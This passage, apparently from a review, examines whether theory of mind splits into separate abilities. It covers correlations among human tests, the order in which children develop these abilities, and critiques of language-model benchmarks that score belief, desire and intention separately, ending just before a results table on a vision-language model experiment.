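Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, asked whether theory-of-mind tests have more in common with one another than with intelligence tests. She recruited adults online and analysed results from 203 of them on nine tests. Three tests measured fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and three measured crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge. The others were three theory-of-mind tests:

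- **The Eyes test**, with its full set of 36 photographs.
- **The Short Stories Questionnaire**, in which people look for remarks that could upset a character.
- **The director task**, in which an on-screen figure asks for an object on a set of shelves. Some objects are hidden from him, so if he asks for "the small cup", the participant must ignore an even smaller cup that he cannot see.

The theory-of-mind tests correlated with one another at .17 to .24. Each correlated more strongly with Raven's matrices, a fluid intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns (.41 for the Eyes test, .33 for the stories and .32 for the director task).

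Navarro then compared statistical models of how the nine tests group together. A model with one general factor fitted badly. Her three-factor model, with theory of mind as a separate factor, at first implied impossible correlations above 1 between factors. She then allowed the Eyes test to count towards both theory of mind and fluid intelligence. The revised model fitted about as well as one that had no theory-of-mind factor and treated all three theory-of-mind tests as measures of fluid intelligence, but neither fitted very well.

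Navarro concludes that the theory-of-mind tests do not measure one ability but do measure more than general intelligence. Her results support the first conclusion better than the second. If a model without a theory-of-mind factor fits the data about as well, there is little reason to prefer the model that has one.

Two theory-of-mind tests can correlate for reasons other than a shared ability to reason about minds. In *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, scores on the Eyes test correlated at .42 with Strange Stories about mental states, but also at .35 with control stories about physical events. The sample mixed children with adults, and the adults did better on the Eyes test, so age differences probably raised both correlations.

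The broadest evidence comes from Yeung and colleagues, who reviewed 273 studies that used 75 different measures of adult theory of mind. Of 93 correlations between measures, 63 were at least .19, the typical size in research on individual differences. These results are more favourable than Warnell and Redcay's, but a correlation of .19 is still low. It gives a person a 56% chance of scoring in the same half of the group on both tests. Yeung and colleagues also deliberately favoured higher correlations by using the highest figure whenever a study reported several for the same pair. A few pairs were much more strongly correlated. For example, a test in which people put cartoon pictures in order and answer questions about the characters correlated with the Eyes test at .43 in one study and .54 in another.

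### Other explanations for weak correlations

Weak correlations do not prove that abilities are separate, because flawed tests can also produce them. One obvious possibility is low reliability. The theory-of-mind tests had the lowest reliabilities in Navarro's study, from .66 to .72. In Montgomery and colleagues' study, reliability was only .31 for the shortened Eyes test and .48 for Strange Stories. Higgins, Ross and colleagues (2022) also found that the Eyes test had poor measurement properties in a large US sample.

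The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if both tests were perfectly reliable:

**corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)**

Applied to Navarro's published figures, it gives:

| Kind of test | Observed correlations | Corrected correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | .17 to .24 | .25 to .33 |
| Fluid intelligence | .36 to .56 | .46 to .67 |
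| Crystallised intelligence | .43 to .66 | .52 to .77 |

Unreliability therefore explains only part of the weakness of these correlations. Theory-of-mind tests still agree less with one another than intelligence tests of either kind do. In Montgomery and colleagues' data, the same correction raises the correlation between Strange Stories and false beliefs from .27 to about .47, which is moderate, though corrections this large are imprecise. Yeung and colleagues applied the correction to the eight most popular measures, which raised the number of correlations reaching .19 from 18 to 21 out of 27. They say this does not change the overall picture.

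Ceiling effects could also hide a relationship, because when almost everyone gets nearly full marks, scores differ too little to correlate much with anything. Yeung and colleagues found average scores above 85% on about half of the measures with usable data, including Strange Stories at 87%. Only 26 of the 75 measures were originally meant to detect differences between individual adults. Most of the rest came from research comparing groups, such as people with and without a diagnosis.

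But ceiling effects cannot explain all the results. Montgomery and colleagues' students averaged only 76% on Strange Stories and 73% on the Eyes test, and scores varied widely on both, yet the two tests correlated at only .08. Warnell and Redcay also found wide variation on all their tests.

Narrow samples have a similar effect. Suppose two tests correlate at .50 in the whole population. Among students whose scores on one test are only half as spread out, the correlation would be about .28 by the standard formula. This objection applies to Montgomery and colleagues, who tested students of about the same age, but much less to Navarro, whose participants were aged 18 to 69. Samples with a wide age range can have the opposite problem, because older children do better than younger ones on most tests, which makes the tests correlate even if they measure unrelated skills. Montgomery and colleagues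 chose a narrow age range partly to avoid this.

The hardest objection to answer is that the tests differ in format. Choosing a word for a photograph, explaining a white lie aloud and clicking on a cup each require different skills besides theory of mind, and those skills could obscure what the tests have in common. Researchers can address this by giving people several tests and estimating the factor the tests share. Yeung and colleagues report that studies of this kind have found a single theory-of-mind factor in early childhood, middle childhood and adolescence.

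Other studies of children are less consistent. Among those that Montgomery and colleagues describe, one found a correlation of .34 between scores on the Strange Stories and animated triangles tasks in 137 ten-year-olds, and another found a correlation of only .06 between Strange Stories and false-belief scores in 107 children aged 7 to 13. A third, with 466 schoolchildren, found three factors: social reasoning, reasoning about ambiguity, and recognising breaches of social norms.

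The number of factors also depends on which measures researchers include in the analysis. Asgarizadeh, Shoumali and Tahan (2025), in *The common structure of mentalizing*, pooled items from eight measures and found ten factors. One concerned difficulty in regulating emotions and impulses, which is very different from predicting where Mara will look.

Some tests may measure something other than theory of mind. Yeung and colleagues cite evidence that the Eyes test measures the perception of emotions. If so, its weak link with Strange Stories is little evidence about whether theory of mind is unified. Its answer key is also a problem, because nothing establishes what a person in a photograph was feeling in the way that the story establishes Mara's belief. In *Theoretical limitations on mindreading measures*, Conway, Long and colleagues ask how researchers can measure mindreading accurately when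 the "correct" answer has no such basis.

People may differ in how inclined they are to think about minds, as well as in how well they do it. Pomareda, Devine and Apperly (2024), in *Mindreading quality versus quantity*, asked 128 students to explain scenes from films. They counted the mental-state words in each answer and separately rated how well the answer fitted the scene. A one-factor model and a model with separate factors for quantity and quality both fitted the data acceptably. The two-factor model predicted more, because students who used more mental-state words tended to be more religious, while those who gave better explanations tended to be less so. This is slim evidence that quantity and quality are separate factors, since the researchers also examined several other outcomes, and neither factor was related to the students' reported motivation to read minds.

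Despite these objections, the adult evidence still supports the conclusion that a score on one common theory-of-mind test does not predict the score on another well. This evidence does not show that belief attribution, desire reasoning and intention inference are separate abilities. Neither Navarro nor Montgomery and colleagues scored the three separately, and a single Strange Story can require all of them.

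### The order in which children learn

Research on children does separate desires from beliefs. In 2004 the psychologists Henry Wellman and David Liu published a scale of five tasks, from the one that children usually pass first to the one they pass last:

1. **Diverse desires:** another person may want something different from what the child wants.
2. **Diverse beliefs:** another person may hold a different opinion, when the child does not know who is right.
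3. **Knowledge access:** someone who has not looked inside a box does not know what it contains.
4. **False belief:** someone may believe something that the child knows is untrue.
5. **Hidden emotion:** someone may feel one thing and show another.

In the first task, a child who prefers biscuits might hear about a man who prefers carrots, and then say which snack he will choose. *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* describes later versions of the scale, which add sarcasm as a sixth step. Children pass the last steps much later than the first. According to Yeung and colleagues, about half of children aged 6 to 7½ pass the hidden-emotion task, and 79% of those aged 7½ to 11½ do. *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies*, by Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues, reports that only 41% of the older group pass the sarcasm task.

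The scale has no separate step for intentions, but children seem to understand simple ones very early. In a 2005 experiment by Tanya Behne and colleagues, infants aged 9 to 18 months grew more impatient with an adult who was unwilling to hand them a toy than with one who tried but could not. Six-month-olds reacted the same way to both.

A typical three-year-old can reason about desires but lacks much of the ability to attribute beliefs. This does not show that the two are separate abilities, because a single ability that improves with age would produce the same pattern if questions about desires were easier. Children can add before they can do long division, and that alone does not show that arithmetic is two abilities. A child who passes a late step on the scale has usually passed the earlier ones too, as expected if all the steps measured the same thing at increasing difficulty.

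Two unrelated abilities that matured at different ages would produce the same order, so the order cannot show whether theory of mind is one ability. In the terms used for models A and B, it is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require children who understand false beliefs but not differing desires, and the scale implies that very few such children exist.

False-belief tasks may also be harder for a reason unrelated to beliefs, which is that a child has to hold back what she knows about where the object is. Navarro describes studies in which preschoolers who were better at suppressing a first response also did better on theory-of-mind tasks, even after the researchers controlled for age and verbal ability. In another study, four-year-olds did worse on a false-belief task when the character wanted to avoid the object rather than find it. Both versions involve one belief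 and one desire, so combining the two can be difficult even for a child who understands each.

Differences between cultures in the order children pass these tasks are more informative. Children in the United States and Australia usually pass the diverse beliefs task before the knowledge access task. Wellman and colleagues found the opposite order in Beijing in 2006, as did Ameneh Shahaeian and colleagues in Iran in 2011. No single ranking by difficulty fits both orders, so the two tasks must draw on at least partly different knowledge or experience. One common explanation is that some families talk more about differences of opinion and others more about learning what is true.

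The two tasks in this reversal are both about what people think or know. Diverse desires came before false belief in all four countries, so the comparison provides no double dissociation between desire and belief. The reversal may not even reflect separate abilities, because children with the same general capacity could find one kind of example easier if they have had more practice with it.

### What applies to language models

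Correlations between test scores depend on who takes the tests as well as what the tests measure, so the human correlations do not predict how scores will correlate across models. The close link in Jev-ToM between scores on beliefs and scores on goals, desires and intentions came partly from the wide range of models tested, whereas the students tested by Montgomery and colleagues were far more alike. Neither result shows how closely these scores would correlate among closely matched leading models.

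Researchers also cannot assume that models acquire abilities in the order that children do, so a model that succeeds on a "late" step may not have mastered the earlier ones. Young children who fail a false-belief task typically point to where the object really is, so they would get a true-belief question right. On the reworded ToMi questions, o3-mini showed the reverse pattern, failing most of the true-belief ones.

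Quesque and Rossetti's conditions carry over to models better, because they concern the questions rather than the people answering them. The simpler process to rule out might be matching the story to a familiar type, as Claude seems to have done with the flower on the suitcase. The second condition needs some adapting, since it is unclear whether a model has preferences of its own to set aside. A tester could instead give the character an unusual wish, so that a model that assumes the most common preference will get the answer wrong.

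Language comprehension can affect theory of mind scores in both people and models. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite a study in which it predicted nearly half the variation in people's false-belief scores. A text benchmark depends on it even more, because the model receives only text.

Adult tests of theory of mind correlate too weakly with one another to show that the abilities they measure go together in people, so benchmark designers cannot use the human research to defend a single score. The weak correlations do not justify separate axes either, because many other explanations for them remain.

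Yeung and colleagues describe the evidence that would support separate components of theory of mind in people, and the same design would work for models. Researchers would give the same test-takers several tests of each proposed ability. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities. The abilities should still correlate with one another, which would justify treating them as parts of theory of mind. For models, each ability would need questions in several formats and control stories of similar length and complexity that involve no mental states. Without those controls, a strong correlation between belief and intention scores might only mean that some models follow long stories better than others.

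## Benchmarks that score beliefs, desires and intentions separately

Several benchmarks score belief, desire and intention separately. Some use a large collection of short stories, sorted by the ability each question should require. Others ask about several mental states in one conversation, or about a goal, a belief and a belief about someone else's goal in one scene. Most published results are for models released in 2023 and 2024, so they are a better guide to the tests than to current models.

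### Sorting questions by ability

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ToMBench*, kept six of the seven ATOMS categories as axes: emotion, desire, intention, knowledge, belief and non-literal communication. They left out percepts, which they thought required visual cues. They labelled each question with one of 31 narrower abilities. The eight psychological tests they started from covered only 19 of these, so they wrote at least 20 questions for each of the other 12.

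One knowledge question concerns Tara, a robot in an undersea city with no flying creatures. Tara has never heard of any, but swings its arms in a way that looks like flapping wings. The reader has to say whether Tara is imitating an eagle, a butterfly, a bat or a fish moving its fins. The answer is the fish, because nobody can imitate an animal they have never heard of.

The researchers, who were trained by psychologists, wrote the stories in Chinese and used GPT-4 to translate them into English. A second researcher answered each question and discussed any disagreements with the writer, and a third helped settle those that remained. Their final agreement of 99.4% came after these discussions, so it does not show how often two readers would independently choose the same answer.

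On the English version, GPT-4 (the November 2023 release) scored 84.7% on intention, 84.0% on non-literal communication, 82.8% on belief, 75.7% on emotion, 69.7% on desire and 52.1% on knowledge. Twenty graduate students who took the Chinese version scored 90.4% on intention, 89.3% on belief and 82.2% on knowledge. GPT-4 was about 6 points behind the students on intention and belief, and about 30 points behind on knowledge.

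*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach on a larger scale, with 46 tasks and 8,513 questions. It restored perception as a seventh axis and put five tasks that draw on more than one axis into a separate "comprehensive" group. It tested 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max.

The team adapted most tasks from psychology and wrote five to ten examples of each. For most tasks, GPT-5.1 then generated many more examples, with proposed answers. Two graduate students answered each question independently. If either student's answer differed from GPT-5.1's, or either reported a fault, another member of the team consulted them and revised or discarded the question.

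Each question has four options, and the models had to answer with a letter and no reasoning. Tong and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in different orders, and averaged the results over Chinese and English. The Llama 2 models scored 45 to 55% overall, while the best models of late 2025 scored above 80%.

Most scores on emotion, desire and non-literal communication were between 80% and 95%. Scores on belief and knowledge varied widely between models. The median perception score was only about 20%, but such low scores would barely lower an overall average, because only two of the 46 tasks test perception. A model that scored 20% on both and 85% on each of the others would still average 82%.

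### Large differences within the desire axis

A score for beliefs, desires or intentions alone can also hide differences between tasks. The models Tong and colleagues tested averaged about 95% accuracy on one desire task, Multiple Desires, but only about 60% on another, the Yummy-yucky task.

In one Multiple Desires story, Tom finds some money and is thinking about how to use it when his aunt offers to pay him for picking apples. The question is what he will do afterwards, and the answer is go to a shop. In a Yummy-yucky story, Ayaka tastes three foods in front of the reader. She enjoys the broccoli, dislikes the carrot and the biscuit, and then asks for some more. The reader is told, "You really enjoy eating cookies, but dislike eating broccoli and carrots", and must choose which food to hand her, with broccoli as the answer.

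Only the second story gives the reader a conflicting preference to set aside, as Quesque and Rossetti require of a theory-of-mind test. Because the question supplies this preference, the test doesn't depend on whether a model has preferences of its own. A model that confused the assigned preference with Ayaka's would choose the biscuit every time. Some weak models may have done this, since Llama-2-7B scored below 20% and Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

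Other desire questions are much easier. Over half of those in CogToM belong to a task about twins who disagree. In one story, Luna wants hotpot and her sister wants steamed fish, and the reader has to say where Luna would take the family if she could choose. The answer repeats a word from the story. If a model scored 60% on the Yummy-yucky task and 90% on the other four desire tasks, its desire score would be 84% if each task counted equally, or 86% if each question did. Either score would hide the model's problem with conflicting preferences.

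GPT-4 shows a similar gap on ToMBench. It correctly answered all 20 English questions about one person's multiple desires, but only 9 of the 20 (45%) about people whose desires differ. The standard error on the lower score is about 11 percentage points, so chance alone cannot explain the gap.

The questions may explain part of it, since people scored 100% on the first set and only 70% on the second. In one of the harder questions, Li Hua, who loves hiking, invites a quiet librarian out for the weekend, and the reader has to say where he plans to take her. Both "hiking" and "library" are options, and either is defensible, depending on whether he is following his taste or hers.

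Tong and colleagues also compared models' scores with the order in which children develop these abilities. Qwen-7B-Chat scored only 5% on the Yummy-yucky task, which very young children can manage, but 71% on questions about hidden emotions, which children master much later. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but 62% on the See-Know task, which requires tracking who was present and awake when someone revealed each piece of information.

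They liken this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find hard what people find easy. But a See-Know story can involve half a dozen people who come, go or sleep, and the models had to answer without writing anything down. The low score may reflect trouble keeping track of so much at once more than trouble linking seeing to knowing.

### Perception scores below chance

A median of 20% on four-option questions is below the 25% expected from guessing. A preference for one letter cannot explain this. Four of the five trials rotated the options through every position, so a model that always answered "A" would be right in exactly one of those four. A score clearly below chance means that something draws models towards wrong answers, some of their replies were unusable, or the answer key contains errors.

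One of the two perception tasks describes four objects on a table, one in each corner. In the published example, the reader sees a pencil and a computer mouse in the near row, with a water bottle and an apple behind them. The questions are about what the people on the left, on the right and opposite would see, and the four answer options are the views from the four sides of the table.

Consistent mistakes could produce very low scores on these questions. A model that always chose the reader's own view would score 0%. One that always confused the left-hand and right-hand views would get only the opposite view right and score 33%. A mixture of such errors could average 20%.

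The other task uses a die whose numbers one to six are replaced, in order, by a sun, a moon, stars, clouds, an umbrella and a snowflake. Opposite faces add up to seven. The question is what someone standing opposite the reader sees when the reader sees the sun. The expected answer is the snowflake, since one and six are opposite. But the die is on a table, so the reader might be looking at its top. In that case the snowflake would be face down, and the other person could not see it.

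Both tasks also require spatial reasoning unrelated to minds. A control question could ask which symbol is on the face opposite the sun. A model that got this wrong would fail the perception question even if it understood that people in different places see different things.

The researchers made the 300 table questions by replacing the object names in five examples, because GPT-5.1 could not produce usable new questions. The answers in the published example are correct, but a mistake in any one of the five would affect about 60 questions. The 300 questions also provide much less independent evidence than 300 different ones would, so the shortfall below 25% may partly result from the few layouts the researchers happened to use.

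Tong and colleagues report complete human agreement on the perception tasks, but their annotation figures show 93.6% agreement on the die questions, and the table questions were not double-annotated. On the die questions, both annotators agreed with GPT-5.1's proposed answer 89.7% of the time. A model that usually gives the right answer when it writes such questions presumably has some ability to solve them, although writing a puzzle is easier than solving one. The ban on written reasoning may therefore explain much of the failure.

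ToMBench shows a systematic error more clearly. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered only one of the 30 questions like the one about Tara correctly in English (3.3%). Random guessing would score that low only about once in 500 attempts. People scored 93.3%, so the questions were answerable. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models' answers reflected associations between words, such as "flapping" and "bird", rather than what the character knew.

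The same kind of evidence would help explain the CogToM result. Researchers could count how often models chose each wrong option, see whether scores rise when models are allowed to reason, and test people who didn't help make the questions. Until then, the 20% figure is weak evidence that models cannot take another person's perspective.

### Several mental states in one conversation

Comparisons between axes are fairer when the questions concern the same events. Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NegotiationToM*, used 395 real conversations in which two people, playing neighbours at a campsite, bargained over food, water and firewood. For each stage of a conversation, the benchmark has three kinds of question:

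- **Desire:** which item does each speaker want most, second most and least?
- **Belief:** what does each speaker think the other's order of preference is?
- **Intention:** what is a speaker trying to do with a particular remark, such as build rapport or find out what the other person wants?

In one conversation, a participant really needs food, does not care much about water, and asks for all the firewood. The participant's order of preference is therefore food, firewood, water, and the other speaker now believes this.

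Five graduate students labelled the desires and beliefs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was .79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 got the complete order right for 63.3% of desires and 58.2% of beliefs, while people scored 91.1% on both.

The belief questions hardly require a separate ability, at least in the published example. Both speakers have heard the whole conversation, so at every stage each has true beliefs about what the other wants. A model could answer the belief questions just by working out the other speaker's desire, which would also explain why belief and desire scores are so close.

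*ToMATO*, a benchmark published in 2025 by Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, creates false beliefs by hiding characters' thoughts from each other. Two copies of Llama-3-70B play characters with different personalities and private goals. Before each line of dialogue, the model playing the speaker completes a thought that the other character does not see, beginning with words such as "I want" or "I think that she feels".

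The hidden thought becomes the correct answer to a question about that moment, and the character's thoughts at other moments become the wrong options. For example, Bob might think that Alice feels relieved when she is frustrated, and a question would ask what he thinks she feels. Each conversation covers only one type of mental state, so the researchers ran each scenario separately for each of their five axes. Crowdworkers and GPT-4o mini then checked the questions, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted.

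These are the scores on questions about what a character thinks, wants, intends, feels or knows, without a second character's view of it:

| Axis | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.1-70B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 76.3 | 82.1 | 87.5 |
| Intention | 80.1 | 85.6 | 96.9 |
| Desire | 81.9 | 88.7 | 93.8 |
| Emotion | 77.2 | 82.2 | 93.8 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 74.8 | 96.9 |

Both models did best on desire and worst on knowledge. People answered only 32 questions per axis, so each answer was worth about 3 points and the order of their scores means little. The knowledge gap is still notable, because Llama-3.1-70B was 22 points behind people there and only 5 behind on desire.

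*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DynToM, a benchmark that follows characters through five connected scenes. It scores belief, emotion, intention and action separately, but has no separate score for desire. In one example, Angela believes that Kevin is unhappy in his job, feels concerned, and intends to talk to him about it. In the next scene, her concern has grown and she intends to suggest training courses. Some questions cover her state of mind in one scene, and others cover how or why it changes.

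The benchmark has 78,100 questions. GPT-4-Turbo planned each character's mental states and then wrote dialogue to match, so the correct answers came from the plan. Four people rated the plans, scenes and questions, and the researchers discarded or regenerated any that averaged below 4 out of 5.

| Axis | GPT-4o, one scene | GPT-4o, changes | People, one scene | People, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
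| Belief | 80.9 | 44.5 | 83.8 | 77.6 |
| Emotion | 91.7 | 45.8 | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| Intention | 87.5 | 51.9 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| Action | 95.1 | 55.6 | 76.7 | 76.3 |

GPT-4o scored 36 to 46 points lower on questions about changes than on questions about single scenes. Within each kind of question, its scores for different mental states differed by at most about 14 points. A reader would therefore learn more about where this model fails from separate scores for single scenes and changes than from separate scores for belief and intention.

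The one-scene scores may also be too high, because a model could eliminate many options by their grammar without understanding the scene. When the question is about Angela's belief, the wrong options include her emotion and intention in the same scene. In the example, her belief is a statement about Kevin, her emotion is "concerned for Kevin", and her intention begins with "to talk".

### Goals and beliefs about goals in one scene

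MuMA-ToM, a 2024 benchmark, tests models on both goals and beliefs in household scenes presented in video and text. Its questions cover what a character believes, whether one character is trying to help or hinder another, and what one character believes the other's goal is.

For example, suppose Mara is looking for tea, but Jon thinks she wants to make coffee and puts the coffee on the table for her. A model that judged Jon's goal only by the result of his action would miss that he is trying to help, because the coffee is no use to her.

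In such a scene, a model has to work out what Jon believes about Mara's goal before it can recognise Jon's own goal. A mistake about the belief will usually cause a mistake about the goal, so the separate scores can show where a model goes wrong but do not measure independent abilities. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both performed well below people on the benchmark when it was published.

### Why questions are hard to assign to one axis

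All these benchmarks depend on researchers' judgement about which ability a question tests, and researchers do not always agree. ToMBench and CogToM both include a question about a girl who wants to persuade her father to take her to a noisy amusement park. Chen and colleagues classify it as a test of how desires influence actions and emotions, while Tong and colleagues classify it as a test of understanding that people want different things. Answering it also requires judging which argument would change the father's belief about the noise.

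In that case both labels at least belong to the desire axis. "Sequence false beliefs", which ToMBench counts as part of belief, is a more serious problem. One of its questions asks why a boy is disappointed with the bicycle he got for his birthday. The answer is that he was hoping for a computer, so the question is about a desire. Tong and colleagues disagreed with this use of the label and gave the same name to a very different task, in which characters return to find that someone has moved a cabbage.

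Some questions on these axes are not about mental states. In ToMBench, "Where is the sweatshirt now?" counts towards the belief score and "Who wins the composition competition?" counts towards the non-literal communication score, though both would normally be control questions.

The intention labels in NegotiationToM have a different weakness. Chan and colleagues converted them from existing labels for negotiation strategies instead of labeling intentions directly, and "non-strategic" became "no intention". In the published example, one participant proposes to take all the firewood and points out that the other is close to the forest and won't need any. The answer key labels this remark "no intention". One of the available labels is trying to play down the other person's needs, but a model that chose it would be marked wrong.

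Even a well-labelled question may need several inferences. In one CogToM intention question, a man adds fluid to a patient's drip in four versions of a story, and the reader must find the version where his intention and the outcome differ in harmfulness. In the correct version, the bottle is labelled with a warning of a fatal overdose but contains harmless saline, so he meant harm and caused none. The reader must infer the man's belief from the label, infer his intention, and compare it with the outcome, for up to four versions. A wrong answer does not show which of these steps failed.

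In DynToM's stories, characters' beliefs influence their emotions, both influence their intentions, and all three lead to actions. These links are realistic, but they often let a model guess one mental state from another.

Axes also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the abilities they are named after. Chen and colleagues point out that many of ToMBench's faux pas questions have only two options, which raises scores. In NegotiationToM, a desire or belief answer counts only if all three preferences are right. Intention is scored by F1, which combines the share of a model's chosen labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it chose. GPT-4's 63.3% on desire and 34.9% on intention are therefore on different scales. Jev-ToM inherits such differences from the benchmarks it draws on.

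### Questions written by the models being tested

Language models helped to make most of these benchmarks, and some were then tested on them.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the stories or dialogue | Where the correct answers came from | Tested models that helped to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | The researchers | The researchers | GPT-4, which translated the questions |
| CogToM | The researchers and GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1's proposals, checked by people | GPT-5.1 |
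| NegotiationToM | People in real conversations | People's labels | None |
| ToMATO | Llama-3-70B | The hidden thoughts of Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o mini, which checked questions |
| DynToM | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo's plans, checked by people | GPT-4-Turbo |

Questions may be easier for the model that generated them, because the characters think and speak in ways it would predict. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that comparing Llama models with others is unfair on ToMATO, where Llama-3.1-70B came first and Llama-3-70B second. Using a model to check questions can also favour that model. GPT-4o mini helped decide which ToMATO questions were valid, so questions it misunderstood were less likely to be kept.

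A model's advantage on a benchmark it helped to write is not always large enough to show in the rankings. GPT-4-Turbo scored 47.6% on DynToM, behind GPT-4o at 64.0% and Llama-3.1-70B at 57.1%. GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on the See-Know task, which it had helped to write.

The more important risk for separate axes is that the model that writes the thoughts determines what each axis means. In ToMATO, a thought counts as a desire if the model wrote it after "I want", and as an intention if it wrote it after "I will". A character who wants to reach a compromise will probably also intend to reach one, so the same content could appear on either axis. Human checkers can confirm that an answer fits the conversation, but this doesn't show that the question measures desire rather than intention.

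### Whether the axes measure separate abilities

ToMBench publishes enough detail on ten models to check whether two tests of belief reasoning correlate more strongly with each other than with a test of intention reasoning. One belief test covers false beliefs about an object's location, and the other covers the link between beliefs and actions or emotions. The intention test has questions about why people do or say things. Each test has at least 140 questions.

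| Pair of tests | Correlation in English | Correlation in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The two belief tests | .60 | .88 |
| Beliefs linked to actions or emotions, and intention explanations | .92 | .86 |

These correlations, calculated from the published scores, do not support the axes. In English, the test of beliefs and actions correlates much more strongly with the intention test than with the location test, which is the other belief test. In Chinese, the two correlations are almost the same. One likely reason for the difference in English is that the beliefs-and-actions test and the intention test both use stories about ambiguous or puzzling social situations, while the location test uses short, repetitive stories about moved objects. As with Jev-ToM, the small number of models and their wide range of ability limit what these correlations can show.

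ToMATO offers better evidence for a difference between desire and intention. Some of its questions are about what one character wrongly thinks another wants or intends. People scored 78.1% on both sets, so the two are close to matched for human difficulty. All nine models did worse on intention than on desire. Llama-3.1-70B scored 75.9% on desire and 53.6% on intention, and GPT-4o mini scored 71.8% and 47.4%.

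But people answered only 32 questions in each set, so their true scores could easily differ by 10 points or more. The wording may also make the desire questions easier. A rule that picks the option that shares the most words with the question scored 39.2% on desire and 32.8% on intention. The models' gaps are more than 20 points, so this 6-point difference probably explains only part of them. Since all the models scored lower on the same set, this is still a single dissociation.

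NegotiationToM comes closer to a double dissociation. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 by 13 points on desire and 18 on belief, but Claude 2.1 led by 5 points on intention. Claude 2.1 also led on intention with the other two kinds of prompt Chan and colleagues tried. But the most common errors on intention involved choosing too many labels. Claude 2.1 may have been more selective, which would raise its F1 score without any better understanding of what the speakers were trying to do.

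These benchmarks show that models can perform very unevenly on questions counted as equivalent in an overall score. This alone justifies publishing results for each task, as CogToM does, because buyers and developers need to know about a weakness whatever its cause. Attributing the weakness to belief, desire or intention requires more closely matched questions, which paired-task experiments are designed to provide.

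## Experiments designed to separate one ability from another

A model can score lower on one kind of benchmark question than on another for several reasons, and experimenters try to rule out all but one. They can give the same models two tasks that psychologists understand well and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. They can also change one element of a story and keep the rest fixed.

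For example, a researcher could tell a model that answered wrongly exactly what Mara saw and missed, then ask again where Mara will look for the tea. A model that now answers correctly probably had trouble following the events, while one that still gets it wrong has trouble working out what Mara believes from what she saw. An aggregate score counts both original errors as poor theory of mind.

### Knowing what someone sees and acting on it

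Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave two psychology tasks to nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In the first, a simplified version of the director task that Navarro used, three coloured blocks of different sizes sit on a table. A partition hides one of them from the director on the far side, but not from the model. If the large block is hidden and the director asks for the largest to be moved, he must mean the medium one.

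For each of 12 scenes, the models answered two separate prompts without written reasoning, one about which blocks the director could see and one about which block to move. They were right 71.3% of the time about what he could see but only 12.0% of the time about which block to move, where a random choice would be right about a third of the time. On 77.8% of the move questions, they chose the block he could not see.

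The 12.0% average is misleading because Gemini 3.0 Pro got all 12 scenes right and the other eight models got only one right between them. Each result is the majority of three attempts, so a model that scored zero may still have succeeded on some attempts.

Zhang and colleagues ran further tests on seven of the models. When they removed the partition or moved the director to the model's side of the table, every model chose the right block in at least 11 of 12 scenes. The models could therefore see the blocks and understand the instruction. However, a model that always took "the largest block" literally would also pass these tests without considering the director's view.

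Adding a fourth block hardly changed the scores, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that working memory was not overloaded. But six of the seven models had scored zero or one with three blocks, so their scores could hardly have fallen further.

A third prompt asked first what the director could see and then which block to move. Accuracy on the move rose to 59.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. Flash could evidently work out the director's view but did not use it to choose a move unless prompted. In an aggregate score, this would count as a failure of perspective-taking. Load did matter here, since adding a fourth block cut Sonnet's score from 10 to 5.

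The visibility scores may overstate how well Claude Opus 4.7 works out what the director can see. In 12 scenes, the director sat on the model's side of the partition, where nothing was hidden from him, but the model correctly listed what he could see in only 7. It may have treated anything behind a partition as hidden from the director, a rule that gives the right answer in the original scenes without considering where he sits.

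### Reading intentions into moving triangles

The second task used 12 silent clips of the animated triangles that Montgomery and colleagues also gave their students. In four clips, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives another; in four, one chases or follows another; and in four, they drift at random. For each clip, the models saw 16 numbered frames in a single image and described what happened. Three other language models scored the descriptions from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles, and from 0 to 3 for how well they fitted the clip.

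On the clips about persuasion, mockery and deception, the nine models averaged 2.3 for intention and 0.9 for fit. The published averages are 4.3 and 1.7 for typical adults, and 2.9 and 0.5 for autistic adults. All nine models scored closer to autistic adults on these clips, although their average on the other two kinds of clip was closer to typical adults.

Low scores on this task could reflect trouble following a film from still images. When the frames were numbered, five of the nine models attributed the most intention to the persuasion-type clips, less to the chases and the least to the random movement, but none did when the numbers were removed.

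Zhang and colleagues also showed four models the frames in reverse order, which barely changed the average intention score (2.56, compared with 2.65). With only a single frame, the average was still 1.96. Coaxing should not look like coaxing when played backwards, so these models seem to have relied more on the shapes and their arrangement than on the order of events. Their scores are therefore a doubtful measure of intention inference.

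The judges add further uncertainty. They gave the expected scores to 14 published examples, but nobody compared their ratings of the models' descriptions with human ratings. An early version of their instructions included the human average for each kind of clip. Removing it lowered the models' average intention score slightly, from 2.46 to 2.31.

### Whether the two tasks dissociate

This table's last column gives each model's distance from typical adults on the persuasion-type clips, with intention and fit combined, so a smaller number is better. The other columns give the number of scenes correct out of 12.

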